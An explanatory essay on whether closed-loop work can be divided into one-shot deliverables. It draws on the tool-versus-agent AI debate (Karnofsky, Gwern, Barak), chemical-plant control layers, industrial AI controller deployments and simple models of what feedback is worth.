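# Can closed-loop work be divided into one-shot deliverables?

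## What closed-loop work is, and the proposal to divide it

Closed-loop work consists of acting, observing the result and using the observation to choose the next action. Chemical plant operators work this way, as do engineers who cool data centers, keep cloud services running or test changes to websites. A translator or bridge designer instead delivers a finished product, which the client can judge before it has any effect on the world. Anyone who buys or builds automation may want to know whether a closed-loop job can be divided into such products without losing most of its value. Writers on artificial intelligence also disagree about this question. Some expect that AI systems that only produce outputs, for people to use as they see fit, could be extraordinarily useful. Others expect these systems to be displaced by ones that act for themselves.

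### The parts of a loop

A thermostat is about the simplest closed loop. It measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with a target called the set point (say, 21 °C), and switches the heating on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm. The rule that turns each reading into a switch position is the controller, which in most modern equipment is code. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from the rewards that follow its actions, a controller is called a policy. An open window or a cold night is a disturbance, a change from outside that moves the room away from the set point. The loop period is the time between one observation-and-action and the next, perhaps a minute for a thermostat.

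A loop is closed when each action depends on the observed results of earlier actions. Suppose the owner replaces the thermostat with a timer that runs the boiler from six to nine every morning. The loop is then open, because the owner has fixed the whole sequence of actions before seeing any result. A timer is cheaper and has fewer parts, and in steady weather it may do nearly as well. But it cannot correct its errors, so if somebody leaves a window open, the boiler still runs for the same three hours.

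Feedforward lies between open and closed loops. A heating system with a sensor on the outside wall can detect a cold front and turn up the boiler before the room cools. It responds to a measured cause of trouble, but the sensor doesn't measure what the heating has achieved. Some textbooks use "feedforward" and "open loop" interchangeably, which hides a useful difference, because the timer is open loop and responds to no measurement. Let y(t) be the room temperature at time t, d(t) the outdoor temperature and u(t) the heating. A closed loop sets u(t) = π(y(t)), where π is the controller. Feedforward sets u(t) = φ(d(t)), where φ is a rule for responding to the weather. An open loop is a list u(1), u(2), …, u(T), completed before the first reading. Good heating systems often combine feedback and feedforward, and use the feedback to correct the feedforward rule's errors.

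Larger installations stack loops in levels. A chiller, the machine that cools water for a big building's air conditioning, has a controller that adjusts the compressor every few seconds to hold the water at, say, 7 °C. An operator or a second program may raise the set point, the value the upper level gives the controller to hold, to 8 °C when the building empties in the evening. At the next level, a manager reads the monthly electricity bill and decides whether the operators' habits need to change. All three levels are closed loops, with periods of seconds, hours and a month, and an owner need not treat them alike.

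A one-shot deliverable is an output that its maker finishes and hands over, and that the recipient judges before anyone knows its effects in the world. A schedule of water temperatures for tomorrow is one if the building manager accepts or rejects it based on whether it respects the equipment's limits and does well in a simulation of the building. An engineer whose task is to write a good schedule by those tests has an output-directed objective, a goal that concerns the quality of the output itself. If the task is instead to lower the electricity bill, the objective is world-directed, because it concerns a state of the world that the schedule is meant to bring about. Engineers with these two objectives might write the same schedule, but the next day only the one trying to lower the bill has a reason to find out whether the operators followed it, and to press them if they did not.

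### A tool that displays, an agent that executes

In AI, the proposal to stop at the output is usually traced to Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He complained that the institute assumed a powerful AI would be an agent, and he offered an alternative.

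Karnofsky's tool and agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool shows A to its user, along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and other actions that score well. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by such things as distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, which the driver may take, alter or ignore. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software separates the calculation from the execution, so a programmer can replace the instruction to execute the action with an instruction to communicate it.

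A tool still works within a feedback loop, but a person closes it, as when the driver meets a traffic jam and asks for another route. Elsewhere in the same essay, Karnofsky objects to releasing a very powerful AI on the basis of theory alone, because "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". The tool has less control over what it learns. It takes the data set D as fixed, apart perhaps from a short list of safe queries, and if more data would help, it displays a proposal for collecting them. This slows exploration, which means taking an action partly to learn what it does. A cooling tool might propose running the water two degrees warmer for an hour to see how the building responds, but somebody has to agree first. Karnofsky allows that people could drop particular steps of review once experience had shown that they were safe to skip.

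P may well describe the world, as travel time does. In Karnofsky's account, the tool still has no world-directed objective, because no line of the program instructs it to make P large and it stops after displaying the result. This is convincing for one route on one evening, but it is much less clear that it holds for ten thousand displays in a row, each calculated from the results of the last.

Karnofsky also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theories, and that the right response was security against the launch of unsafe agents. This answer addresses a race for power, but it has little bearing on an ordinary firm that wants to save an operator's salary.

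### The person as the slowest step

That firm is where the best-known reply begins. The independent researcher Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will win on economic grounds, because a person who has to approve every action becomes the slowest part of the process. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let a person take up a share h of each cycle and the machine the remaining 1 − h. If the machine becomes s times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

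1 / (h + (1 − h)/s),

which can never exceed 1/h, however large s grows. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, h is 0.5 and the firm can at most double its speed, which Gwern calls a crippling disadvantage. The pressure also increases as the machine improves. After a tenfold speed-up of the machine's half, the cycle takes 0.55 of its old length and the person accounts for 91 percent of it. Removing the person at that point makes the cycle eleven times faster, where at the start it would have made it only twice as fast.

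Gwern reads the collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital this way. No firm in that business could keep many people in its loops and stay profitable, so when the software went wrong, nobody was in a position to understand the fault and intervene before the losses mounted. The collapse is evidence both of how strong the commercial pressure is and of the harm that comes from giving in to it.

The arithmetic is correct, but how much it matters depends on h, which varies enormously from job to job. Suppose a cooling plant needs four and a half minutes to respond to a change and an operator needs thirty seconds to approve the next one. The operator then takes up a tenth of the cycle, and removing that step speeds up the cycle by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11 percent. (Gwern rounds this to 10 percent in a similar example.) Even that gain is useful only if the plant runs better when it is adjusted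 more often. Amdahl's law puts a limit on speed, which matters a great deal in trading but rather little in a building whose temperature drifts over an hour. The plant must also pay the operator to approve a change every five minutes through the night, whether or not the delay does any harm.

A person with the right to veto a program's choices can make the results worse, even with plenty of time to decide. Gwern recounts the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the program did most of the playing and the human picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess is a favorable case for the program, though, because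 the program has complete information about the board, whereas a plant operator may know about a leaking valve that no sensor reports.

Gwern's economic argument rests on the claim that customers want to be at their destination without having driven, rather than to get good advice about the route. In the terms used above, buyers have world-directed objectives and regard an output as a poor substitute. Gwern grants that regulation, unusual local circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

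### Why an agent can always match a tool

Gwern also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing but communicate, which makes it a tool, so it can match a tool in every case and do better where acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future to make up for what it loses by exploring.

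With those conditions the proof works, but it shows only that the best agent is no worse than the best tool. The difference could be nothing or nearly the whole value of the job. The proof also compares two machines, while a firm that divides a job is choosing between an agent on its own and a tool together with the people who act on its outputs. Those people close the loop too, more slowly and sometimes with better information, and the proof doesn't show how much is lost when they do it instead of an agent.

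Gwern's other argument does give a reason to expect a real difference. A system that chooses its own actions also chooses its own data. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need. Similarly, a data set of random robot arm movements will probably contain no successful grip, so a system that learns only from that data never sees one, whereas a system that tries its best guess, observes the outcome and tries again can learn to grip. These gains come from feedback itself, and a person who carries out the trials on the system's advice can get many of them. How many depends on how often the person is willing to run a trial and report the result.

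### Specialization, and a forecast for the whole economy

In May 2023, the computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern in a comment, posted as boazbarak, under his own essay *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*. He argued that tools and agents specialize more than they compete. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he does not claim that a human must always be in the loop. Most of the computation behind a language model's capability goes into training it to predict text from a fixed body of data. A developer cannot run trillions of training steps if each has to wait for an action to produce a reward in the world. He thinks a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would be an "intelligence forklift", a predictor that accounts for 99.9 percent of the computing, with a thin layer of adaptation on top.

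Barak is describing how the capability is made, so a reader could accept all of it and still think the finished system should act. He does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. His 99.9 percent is also an illustration from 2023, and it shrinks if developers spend more on reinforcement learning afterwards. He expects systems that work on their own for long periods to consist of pieces that each make progress a person can follow, just as a car that drives from New York to Los Angeles will do it as many short trips. If he is right, someone could divide long jobs at the boundaries between these pieces, although even a short trip is closed-loop driving. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) makes a stronger forecast on the same side. By Gwern's summary, it argues that AI tools with narrow domains will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

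An attempt to put numbers on the whole dispute comes from the research organization RAND. There Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, modeled two extreme economies from 2025 to 2045. Output in both follows a standard growth equation,

Y = K^α [A(H + ωM)]^(1−α),

where K is capital, A technology, H the number of human workers, M the number of AI agents, and ω the number of human workers that one agent is worth. The exponent α, capital's weight in production, is 0.35. In "Tool World" M is zero. AI helps only by making human researchers more productive, so that each counts as somewhere between 1.1 and 1.9 researchers. In "Agent World" ω lies between 1 and 10, agents also do research by themselves, their number rises with spending on computers, and from some year between 2026 and 2030 they can begin to replicate themselves. Sytsma assumes that all problems of safety and control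 have been solved and that the transition causes no disruption.

Across 1,000 simulations with different parameter values, Tool World grew by an average of 2.0 percent a year and Agent World by 5.8 percent, with a median of 4.6. By 2045, the average Agent World economy was about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's. Tool World did better in roughly 2 percent of the runs, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

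A gap of nearly four percentage points a year would be enormous, but much of it follows from the model's set-up. Sytsma calls the result unsurprising, because the human population limits growth in Tool World by definition and does not in Agent World. The input that best predicts the size of the gap is the number of agents that a given amount of hardware can support. The model therefore estimates the value of labor that people can manufacture. It does not include observation, delay or error correction, so it cannot be used to estimate what a cooling plant would lose if a person approved each change of set point. It is also unclear which world a thermostat belongs to, since it acts all day without anyone's approval, yet nobody would call it a replacement for a worker.

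### Four things to hand over

The thermostat suggests that a straight choice between tool and agent is too simple. Its maker designed, finished and sold the controller as a one-shot deliverable, which the buyer could test before installing, yet the controller runs a closed loop. An owner who wants to divide a job could ask for at least four different things instead of the whole job.

The owner might ask for a fixed plan, such as tomorrow's schedule of water temperatures. This is open-loop, so the plan can't adjust for anything the forecast missed. In optimization theory, the adaptivity gap is the worst-case ratio between the best result with adjustment along the way and the best result of a plan fixed in advance. Theorists can calculate or bound it for some problems. The owner might instead ask for a stream of recommendations. In this advisory mode, a person decides whether to carry out each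 action the system recommends, as Google's operators did at first with AI advice on cooling the company's data centers. The loop stays closed, but it runs at the person's speed and includes their mistakes and local knowledge.

With a finished controller, the handover comes earlier. The developer delivers the rule, the buyer tests and installs it, and it then runs at full speed without the developer. The danger is that wear or new equipment changes the plant while the rule stays the same. Finally, the owner can ask for a batch of experiments or changes, all chosen in advance and carried out before any results come in. For example, ten chiller settings could be tried over the next ten nights, one per night, with nobody looking at the figures until all ten trials were over, so the results of the first nine could not inform the tenth.

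The losses have different causes, so the owner has to estimate each of the four separately for every loop. For a chiller's compressor, for example, a fixed plan would go wrong within minutes of the first unexpected change in load, but a finished controller loses almost nothing, and manufacturers ship one with every machine.

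## Separating the fast loops from the slow ones

An owner needs a list of the loops in the job before estimating any losses. For each loop, the list should record what is observed, what changes in response, the loop period, and who or what decides. Chemical plants are a good example to learn from, because their engineers split the work into layers decades ago and have rules for where to divide it.

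The first large continuous plants had one operator for each valve, which soon became impractical, as Skogestad recounts in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023), a review of industrial control methods. Automatic controllers took over the valves, and people moved up to setting the controllers' targets.

### The layers of a plant

A diagram in the trade magazine Control Global (2011) shows the usual hierarchy. Regulatory control works in seconds, supervisory control in minutes, local optimization in about an hour, site-wide optimization in a day and scheduling in weeks. Each layer sends set points or targets to the one below.

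At the bottom, simple controllers move valves to hold flows, levels, pressures and temperatures. The supervisory layer coordinates many of these controllers and keeps the plant close to its limits without crossing them. Where it uses model predictive control, explained below, it typically recalculates about once a minute. Real-time optimization, a program that chooses set points on economic grounds, belongs to the next layer up. In a slightly simplified notation, it looks for the steady operating point with the lowest net cost per second,

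J = p_F F + p_E E − p_P P,

where F is the flow of raw material, E the energy use, P the flow of product, and each p a price. Above the plant are the planners. According to the textbook chapter *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy*, companies allocate production weekly, monthly or quarterly, often by linear programming (a method for finding the best mix of quantities under fixed limits), and pass the result down to the plants.

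People still do much of this work. The lecture slides *Supervisory control* put a manager and a process engineer at the top and a PID controller, the standard simple controller, at the bottom. Either an operator or software may make the decisions in between. The slides describe real-time optimization as rare and manual control as common. Skogestad finds that most plants have no optimization layer, so somebody chooses the economic set points by hand or an engineer builds a rule for them into the control layer. An organization chart and a software inventory would each miss some loops, so the list of loops has to come from watching the work.

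Some academic researchers would prefer a single large controller that handles both the economics and the valves. In theory it can do at least as well as any set of layers, for much the same reason that Gwern's agent can match a tool. But the company must build and maintain a detailed model of the whole plant, and a margin of stability is hard to price. Skogestad also expects little economic benefit from merging the two tasks unless their time scales overlap. He advocates simple layered control, though he grants that centralized methods do better where many variables interact strongly.

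### How a controller calculates its next action

A proportional-integral-derivative controller, or PID controller, starts from the error e(t), the set point minus the measurement. Its output, such as a valve opening, is

u(t) = u₀ + K [ e(t) + (1/τ_I) ∫ e(t) dt + τ_D de(t)/dt ].

The starting value u₀ is the bias. An engineer tunes the controller by choosing the gain K and the times τ_I and τ_D. Suppose the set point for a flow is 20 tonnes an hour and the meter reads 19. With K equal to 2 percentage points of valve opening per tonne an hour, the proportional term opens the valve by 2 points at once. If τ_I is 10 seconds and the error stays the same, the integral term adds another 2 points every 10 seconds. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, and process engineers rarely use it.

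Controllers of the 1920s had only the proportional term, which left a steady gap between measurement and set point, so an operator had to correct the bias by hand. The integral term, which manufacturers called "automatic reset", automated this correction. It is an early case of a machine taking over a slow loop that a person had been closing on top of a fast one.

A PID controller contains no model of the plant. Model predictive control (MPC) does, and the controller uses it to compare possible sequences of moves over the next N time steps. A common version chooses the sequence that minimizes

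J = Σ [ (y_k − y_s,k)ᵀ Q (y_k − y_s,k) + Δu_kᵀ R Δu_k ], summed from k = 0 to N,

subject to limits on valves, temperatures and so on. Here y_k is the list of predicted measurements at step k, y_s,k the list of their set points, and Δu_k the list of changes in the controls. The weights in Q state how much each deviation matters, and those in R how much to discourage abrupt moves. The controller carries out only the first move. At the next step it takes new measurements and solves the whole problem again.

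Each of these calculations is an open-loop plan. A new plan replaces it a minute later, before its errors have had time to grow, which closes the loop and leaves most of each plan unused. Closed-loop work can therefore consist entirely of finished plans if they come often enough, but a planner who has to deliver one every minute is still mostly tied to the loop.

Better control often saves money by letting a plant operate closer to a limit. Suppose a product may contain at most 1 percent of an impurity. If the level swings by 0.4 percentage points either way, operators have to aim for 0.6 percent. A better controller that cuts the swing to 0.1 points lets them aim for 0.9 percent, which usually takes less energy. Engineers call this "squeeze and shift". The faster loop reduces the variation, but someone in a slower loop has to move the set point before the plant saves anything.

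### When the layer below counts as finished

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Vapor rises through it and condenses at the top, and part of the condensed liquid, the reflux, flows back down, which makes the top product purer. Suppose a temperature controller raises the set point for the reflux from 20 to 21 tonnes an hour. The flow takes some time to get there. Engineers describe its speed by the time constant τ, the time that the loop needs to cover 63 percent of the gap. In the simplest, first-order kind of response, the share covered after a time t is

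1 − e^(−t/τ).

The flow has covered 86 percent of the gap after two time constants, 95 percent after three and 98 percent after four. If the temperature controller makes its next change only then, it can treat the flow as already at its set point.

A second argument leads to the same number. Let τ₁ be the time constant of the upper loop and τ₂ that of the lower one. If both are simple first-order loops, their joint behavior depends on the roots of

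τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0.

The roots are real, and the loops settle without oscillating, only if τ₁² ≥ 4τ₁τ₂, which means τ₁/τ₂ must be at least 4. In this idealized model, a ratio of 3 causes only a slight overshoot, but real loops also contain delays. Skogestad reports that at ratios of about 3 or less, the layers start to interact and resonate, and performance suffers even when the plant behaves as designed.

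The column is still too warm because the extra reflux has not arrived, so the temperature controller raises the flow set point again. When both increases take effect, the column becomes too cold, and the correction for that also comes late.

Skogestad's rule of thumb is that the slow loop should take at least 4 times, and preferably 10 times, as long to settle as the fast one. The margin allows for changes in the plant. If wear halves a valve's effect on the flow, the flow loop takes about twice as long to settle. This reduces a ratio of 4 to 2, which causes problems, and a ratio of 10 to 5, which is tolerable.

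The loop period alone does not show how long a change takes. A flow controller with a ten-second time constant may take a reading every second and still need forty seconds to complete a change, so the upper layer has to allow for those forty seconds.

Separation also lets an engineer design the upper layer without knowing how the lower one works. If the supply pressure drops, the flow controller corrects the flow before the column temperature changes much. With strong feedback, the flow follows its set point almost regardless of how the valve responds at different openings, so the engineer designing the temperature loop doesn't need a model of the valve.

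Some processes don't permit this. In a batch process, ingredients go into a vessel and come out hours later as a product, and the contents never reach a steady state. An optimizer that assumes a steady state gives the wrong answer, so engineers may have to include the changes over time in the optimization, or merge layers.

### The loops of a distillation column

Skogestad describes a column with up to four control loops stacked on one valve. If the fastest loop has a time constant of 10 seconds and each loop above it is ten times slower, the slowest has a time constant of 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. At the minimum ratio of 4, it would be 640 seconds, or under eleven minutes, with much less protection against wear. Each extra layer makes correction at the top slower, and how much that delay matters depends on the disturbances. The table uses the ratio of 10 and adds a planning layer.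 A target counts as discrete here if it stays fixed long enough for somebody to check it before it takes effect.

| Observed | Changed | Time scale | Usual decider | How the target arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux flow | Valve opening | 10 seconds | PID controller | Moving number from the temperature loop |
| Column temperature | Set point for reflux flow | 100 seconds | PID controller | Moving number from the composition loop |
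| Composition of the top product | Set point for temperature | 17 minutes | PID or predictive controller, or an operator | Discrete: a purity figure that can stand for an hour or more |
| Quality of the final product downstream | Set point for composition | 2.8 hours | Operator, engineer or slow controller | Discrete: the product specification |
| Demand, prices and stocks | Feed rate and mix of products | Weeks | Planner, often with linear programming | Discrete: the company's sales and profit targets |

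This job is easiest to divide just above the composition loop. An outside engineer could deliver a purity target that the plant checks, accepts and uses for the rest of the morning. Below that point, the targets change every few seconds, too often for anyone to judge each one, but a supplier can still deliver the tuned controller that produces them.

The operator who enters the purity figure will still read the laboratory results and revise the figure every few hours, so delivering one figure is only part of the job.

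### Thirty-five days at Yokkaichi

In a trial in Yokkaichi, Japan, AI directly set the valve openings on a column that produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The column was then owned by the chemical company JSR. Yokogawa (2022), which made the plant's control system, announced jointly with JSR that AI had run the column for 35 days (840 hours), from January 17 to February 21, 2022. The AI had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level and the product within specification, while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam.

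PID control and the plant's more advanced automation had failed at this task because rain or snow could change the outside temperature suddenly. Operators had been deciding how far to open the valves themselves, day and night. The AI therefore took over a loop that people had been closing, even though it was at the level of the valves. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a set of interviews with plant staff, one operator says the software can operate the column's two key valves at the same time, which a person cannot do.

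The 35 days came at the end of an eighteen-month project. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and used it to train a controller by reinforcement learning. They checked the controller against past operating records and then against live readings, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. For a while, operators typed its valve settings into the control system by hand. The controller got direct access only after that, with the existing interlocks (mechanisms that block unsafe operations) still in force. Even so, operators telephoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask if they could switch it off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

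In March 2023, after nearly a year of operation, Yokogawa (2023) and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, announced the software's formal adoption. They reported that it kept control stable across an outdoor temperature range of about 40 °C and used 40 percent less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had. The 40 percent is not a saving for the whole plant. It comes from the supplier and its customer, without a published comparison that would separate the controller's effect from other changes.

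The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether a controller needs revising after the plant changes, which matters to anyone buying a finished one. The 2023 announcement says the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. According to the interviews, however, a new, more stable version started up after the shutdown, in April 2022, and Yokogawa had revised it using data from the plant. The old version might have kept working, but the revised one ran for most of the successful year, so that year's results are weak evidence that a controller can be left unrevised. The staff were also working on a further version, hoping to narrow the variation in liquid level from about 5 percent either way to 2.

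### AI at the other layers

Separately, the Japanese oil company ENEOS also put AI in charge of work that had needed experienced operators, at its Kawasaki refinery. ENEOS (2023) reported that the software had run a butadiene extraction unit continuously since January 2023, and ENEOS (2024) added the refinery's crude oil distillation unit, which it has run since January 2024. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists 24 key operating factors and 930 sensors for the distillation unit, the larger of the two. *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (Indian Chemical News, 2024) reports that the software adjusts 13 valves at once. ENEOS claims better economy and stability than under manual operation. Like the comparison at Yokkaichi, this one is with human operators, so it doesn't show how much a well-designed conventional controller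 would have gained.

By October 2025 Yokogawa's algorithm was also running part of a gas plant at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia. Several reinforcement-learning agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a chemical called amine, which is then regenerated with steam. Aramco, the plant's owner, introduced the agents in three phases, one section at a time. Gas Processing News's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial savings of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* also reports savings of about 5 percent in power and fewer manual interventions. Both describe the detailed evaluation as still under way. The agents learned on a detailed simulator of the plant, which somebody had to build, so the claim in Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has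 reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* that they work "without predefined models" needs qualifying.

One layer up, Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, uses AI to recommend operating points and leaves the decision to people. At its plants in Marl and Antwerp, engineers ran more than a million simulations of possible operating conditions, then trained models to reproduce the results in seconds instead of hours. For a column that separates 1-butene from similar molecules, the software reads current process data and displays an efficient operating point that still meets the product specification. Operators had been using extra energy to keep a safety margin in purity, so this is squeeze and shift with a person moving the set point.

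Evonik reports a saving of about 6 percent in steam per unit of product. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* cites a paper by the company's researchers that found an average drop of 6 percent in daily steam use after the dashboard came into use in late 2024. The per-unit figure is more useful, because daily steam use can also fall when a plant produces less. Both figures come from before-and-after comparisons. The company is now developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically, which would remove the operator's step from this loop.

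Other software only warns operators. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that Honeywell's control-room assistant forecast five potential events at a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gives an average of 5 to 10 minutes for pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies together. An operator can check a reading and change a set point in that time, but controlling the flow through a valve requires much faster responses. Neither article gives the number of false alarms, which can affect whether operators keep paying attention to the warnings.

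Researchers are also trying AI on decisions that fall between a single set point and a whole plan. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve operation recipes, partly because people supervising a plant benefit from a strategy they can interpret. Its results come from a simulated polymerization reactor. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) tests AI agents at the supervisory layer of a standard distillation problem.

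In the working plants, AI has mostly taken over loops that people had been closing, at the valves in Yokkaichi and over the set points in Marl. The "who decides" column of the list is therefore especially useful for dividing another job, because it shows which loops still depend on a person's attention. The speed of each loop then limits what can replace that person.

### A form for another job

The same entries work outside a plant, with one row or sheet for each loop. Starting with the fastest loop and working upward is easiest, because each loop has to wait for the one below it. If a loop is less than about 4 times as fast as the one above it, the two should be recorded as a single loop until someone can speed up the lower one or slow down the upper one.

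That can easily happen in an office. Suppose a sales manager revises the commission scheme every month, but the sales staff need three months to adapt to each one. The manager is then responding to behavior that has not settled, and a consultant who delivered a better scheme each month would have the same problem. The form below is filled in for the temperature loop of the distillation column.

| Entry | What to write down | Temperature loop |
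|---|---|---|
| Observation | The reading or report on which the decision depends | Temperature at one point in the column |
| Action | What the decision changes | Set point for the reflux flow |
| Loop period | Time between one decision and the next | A few seconds |
| Settling time | Time until an action has had nearly all its effect, or about four time constants | 400 seconds |
| Decider | The person, rule or program that chooses the action now | PID controller |
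| Disturbances | What pushes the result off target, and how quickly | Changes in the feed or weather, over minutes |
| Ratio to the loop below | This loop's time constant divided by the lower loop's | 100 seconds ÷ 10 seconds = 10 |
| Source of the target | Who or what supplies it, and how long it stays fixed | Composition controller; seconds |
| Possible deliverable | What somebody could finish and have checked before use | The tuned controller, but not each flow set point |

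## Calculating what feedback is worth

With the loops listed, the owner can estimate for each one how much worse the best fixed plan would do than the best controller that adjusts as results come in. A single equation is often enough for a first estimate:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Here x(t) is the deviation from the set point at step t, and u(t) is the controller's adjustment. The disturbance w(t) is random and independent of earlier disturbances, with an average of zero and a variance (average squared size) of 1. If nobody does anything, each step multiplies a deviation by the factor a. If a step lasts five minutes and a = 0.9, a deviation shrinks by a tenth per step and halves in about 33 minutes, as the temperature of a room might. With a = 1.1, it grows by a tenth per step and doubles in about 36 minutes. A chemical reactor can behave like this if the reaction gives off heat and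 speeds up as it warms.

### What it costs to wait

A controller that sees x(t) can set u(t) = −a·x(t). This cancels everything left over from the past, so x(t+1) equals w(t), which has a variance of 1. No controller can do better in this model, because the newest disturbance arrives after the adjustment.

Suppose the controller then does nothing for a while. One step later, a share a of the old disturbance remains and a new one has joined it, so the variance is a² + 1. By the j-th step after the correction, it is

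1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(j−1)) = (a^(2j) − 1)/(a² − 1).

If corrections come every n steps, the average variance is the mean of this expression over j = 1 to n.

| Time between corrections | Average variance, a = 0.9 | Average variance, a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (every step) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 minutes | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 30 minutes | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 1 hour | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| 2 hours | 4.3 | 105 |
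| Never | settles at 5.3 | grows without limit |

Even if nobody ever corrects the self-stabilizing system, its variance levels off at 1/(1 − a²), or about 5.3, because old disturbances fade as fast as new ones arrive. Feedback at every step therefore lowers the variance by 4.3. Corrections every fifteen minutes keep 82 percent of that benefit, and hourly corrections keep 40 percent. A new plan every morning, based on a fresh reading, keeps only about 2 percent, because a reading is out of date within a few hours.

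An owner can roughly estimate a by timing how long a deviation takes to halve. If that takes h steps, a is 2^(−1/h). With a = 0.5, a fixed plan has a variance of only 1.3, so there is little reason to add feedback. With a = 0.99, a deviation takes nearly six hours to halve and the variance reaches 50. In that slower system, hourly corrections bring the variance down to about 6 and keep 90 percent of the benefit of feedback. Slow loops are therefore good candidates for dividing into one-shot deliverables, since feedback is worth a lot and a person can provide most of that benefit.

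These percentages assume that the loss from a deviation rises with its square, which isn't always true. In the "squeeze and shift" case, the loss depends on the safety margin, which has to be wide enough just before a correction, when the variance is highest. Suppose the margin is two standard deviations (a standard deviation is the square root of the variance) and stays the same all hour. With a = 0.9, the margin is 2.0 under feedback at every step, 4.4 under hourly correction and 4.6 under a fixed plan. Hourly correction keeps only about 7 percent of the benefit, so the owner should decide how to measure the loss from a deviation before using the table.

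Delayed readings do more harm than infrequent corrections. When a = 0.9, the variance is 4.9 if a controller adjusts every five minutes but sees each reading an hour late, and 3.5 if it adjusts once an hour using a fresh reading. When a = 1.1, the variances are 52 and 15.5. An analyst who sends recommendations around the clock using yesterday's data may therefore achieve less than an operator who checks the gauge once an hour.

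The model is too favorable to the fixed plan in one respect, because it includes only disturbances that average out, and a mistake in the plan doesn't. Suppose the planner has overlooked a steady push of 0.3 per step, perhaps from a leaking valve. With a = 0.9 and no feedback, the deviation builds up to 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, which adds 9 to the average squared deviation, more than all the random disturbances together. With correction at every step, the push adds only 0.09. For a new plant that nobody understands well, such mistakes could easily be the main reason to keep the loop closed.

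Corrections also don't have to come at fixed intervals. Nishida and Okano (2026), in *Linear Quadratic Control With Event-Based Control Actions*, study the same arrangement, with an input of zero between corrections, but let the controller choose when to act. Their method plans the timing and size of corrections a few steps ahead, assuming that corrections at fixed intervals will follow. The cost includes a penalty for each correction. They prove that their method's cost is never higher than that of the best corrections at that fixed interval, and that it is strictly lower under some further conditions. A plant could apply the idea by calling the operator when a reading strays, rather than once an hour. The reading would still have to be monitored between calls, but an alarm can do that.

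### The least information that will stabilize a system

For a = 1.1, no fixed plan will work. After two hours without a correction the variance is about 457, and after a day the formula gives a 25-digit number. A real plant would have shut down or failed long before then. Some feedback is essential, and control theorists have worked out the minimum.

Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of width L. One step later the interval has stretched to a·L. A message of R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, so it can tell the controller which of 2^R equal parts of the interval contains x. The uncertainty is then a·L/2^R, and it stays under control only if 2^R is at least a. The controller therefore needs at least

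R = log₂ a

bits per step. A system with several variables has several growth factors, the eigenvalues λ of its matrix, and the minimum is the sum of log₂|λ| over those with a size of at least 1. This is the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Nair and Evans, and Sahai and Mitter, with versions for systems with random disturbances.

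For a = 1.1, the minimum is 0.14 bits per step, or 1.65 bits an hour. That is one yes-or-no answer about every 36 minutes, which is also how long a deviation takes to double. A laboratory result accurate to one part in a hundred can carry 6.6 bits, so an operator who enters one every hour supplies several times the minimum.

The operator still gets an average variance of 15.5, which may be far too high. The theorem concerns whether the deviations stay bounded and puts no useful limit on their size. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) distinguishes the rate needed for stability, which does not depend on the disturbances, from the rate needed for a given quality of control, which does. In practice the theorem rules out the fixed plan and very little else, so the table is a better guide to how often someone must act.

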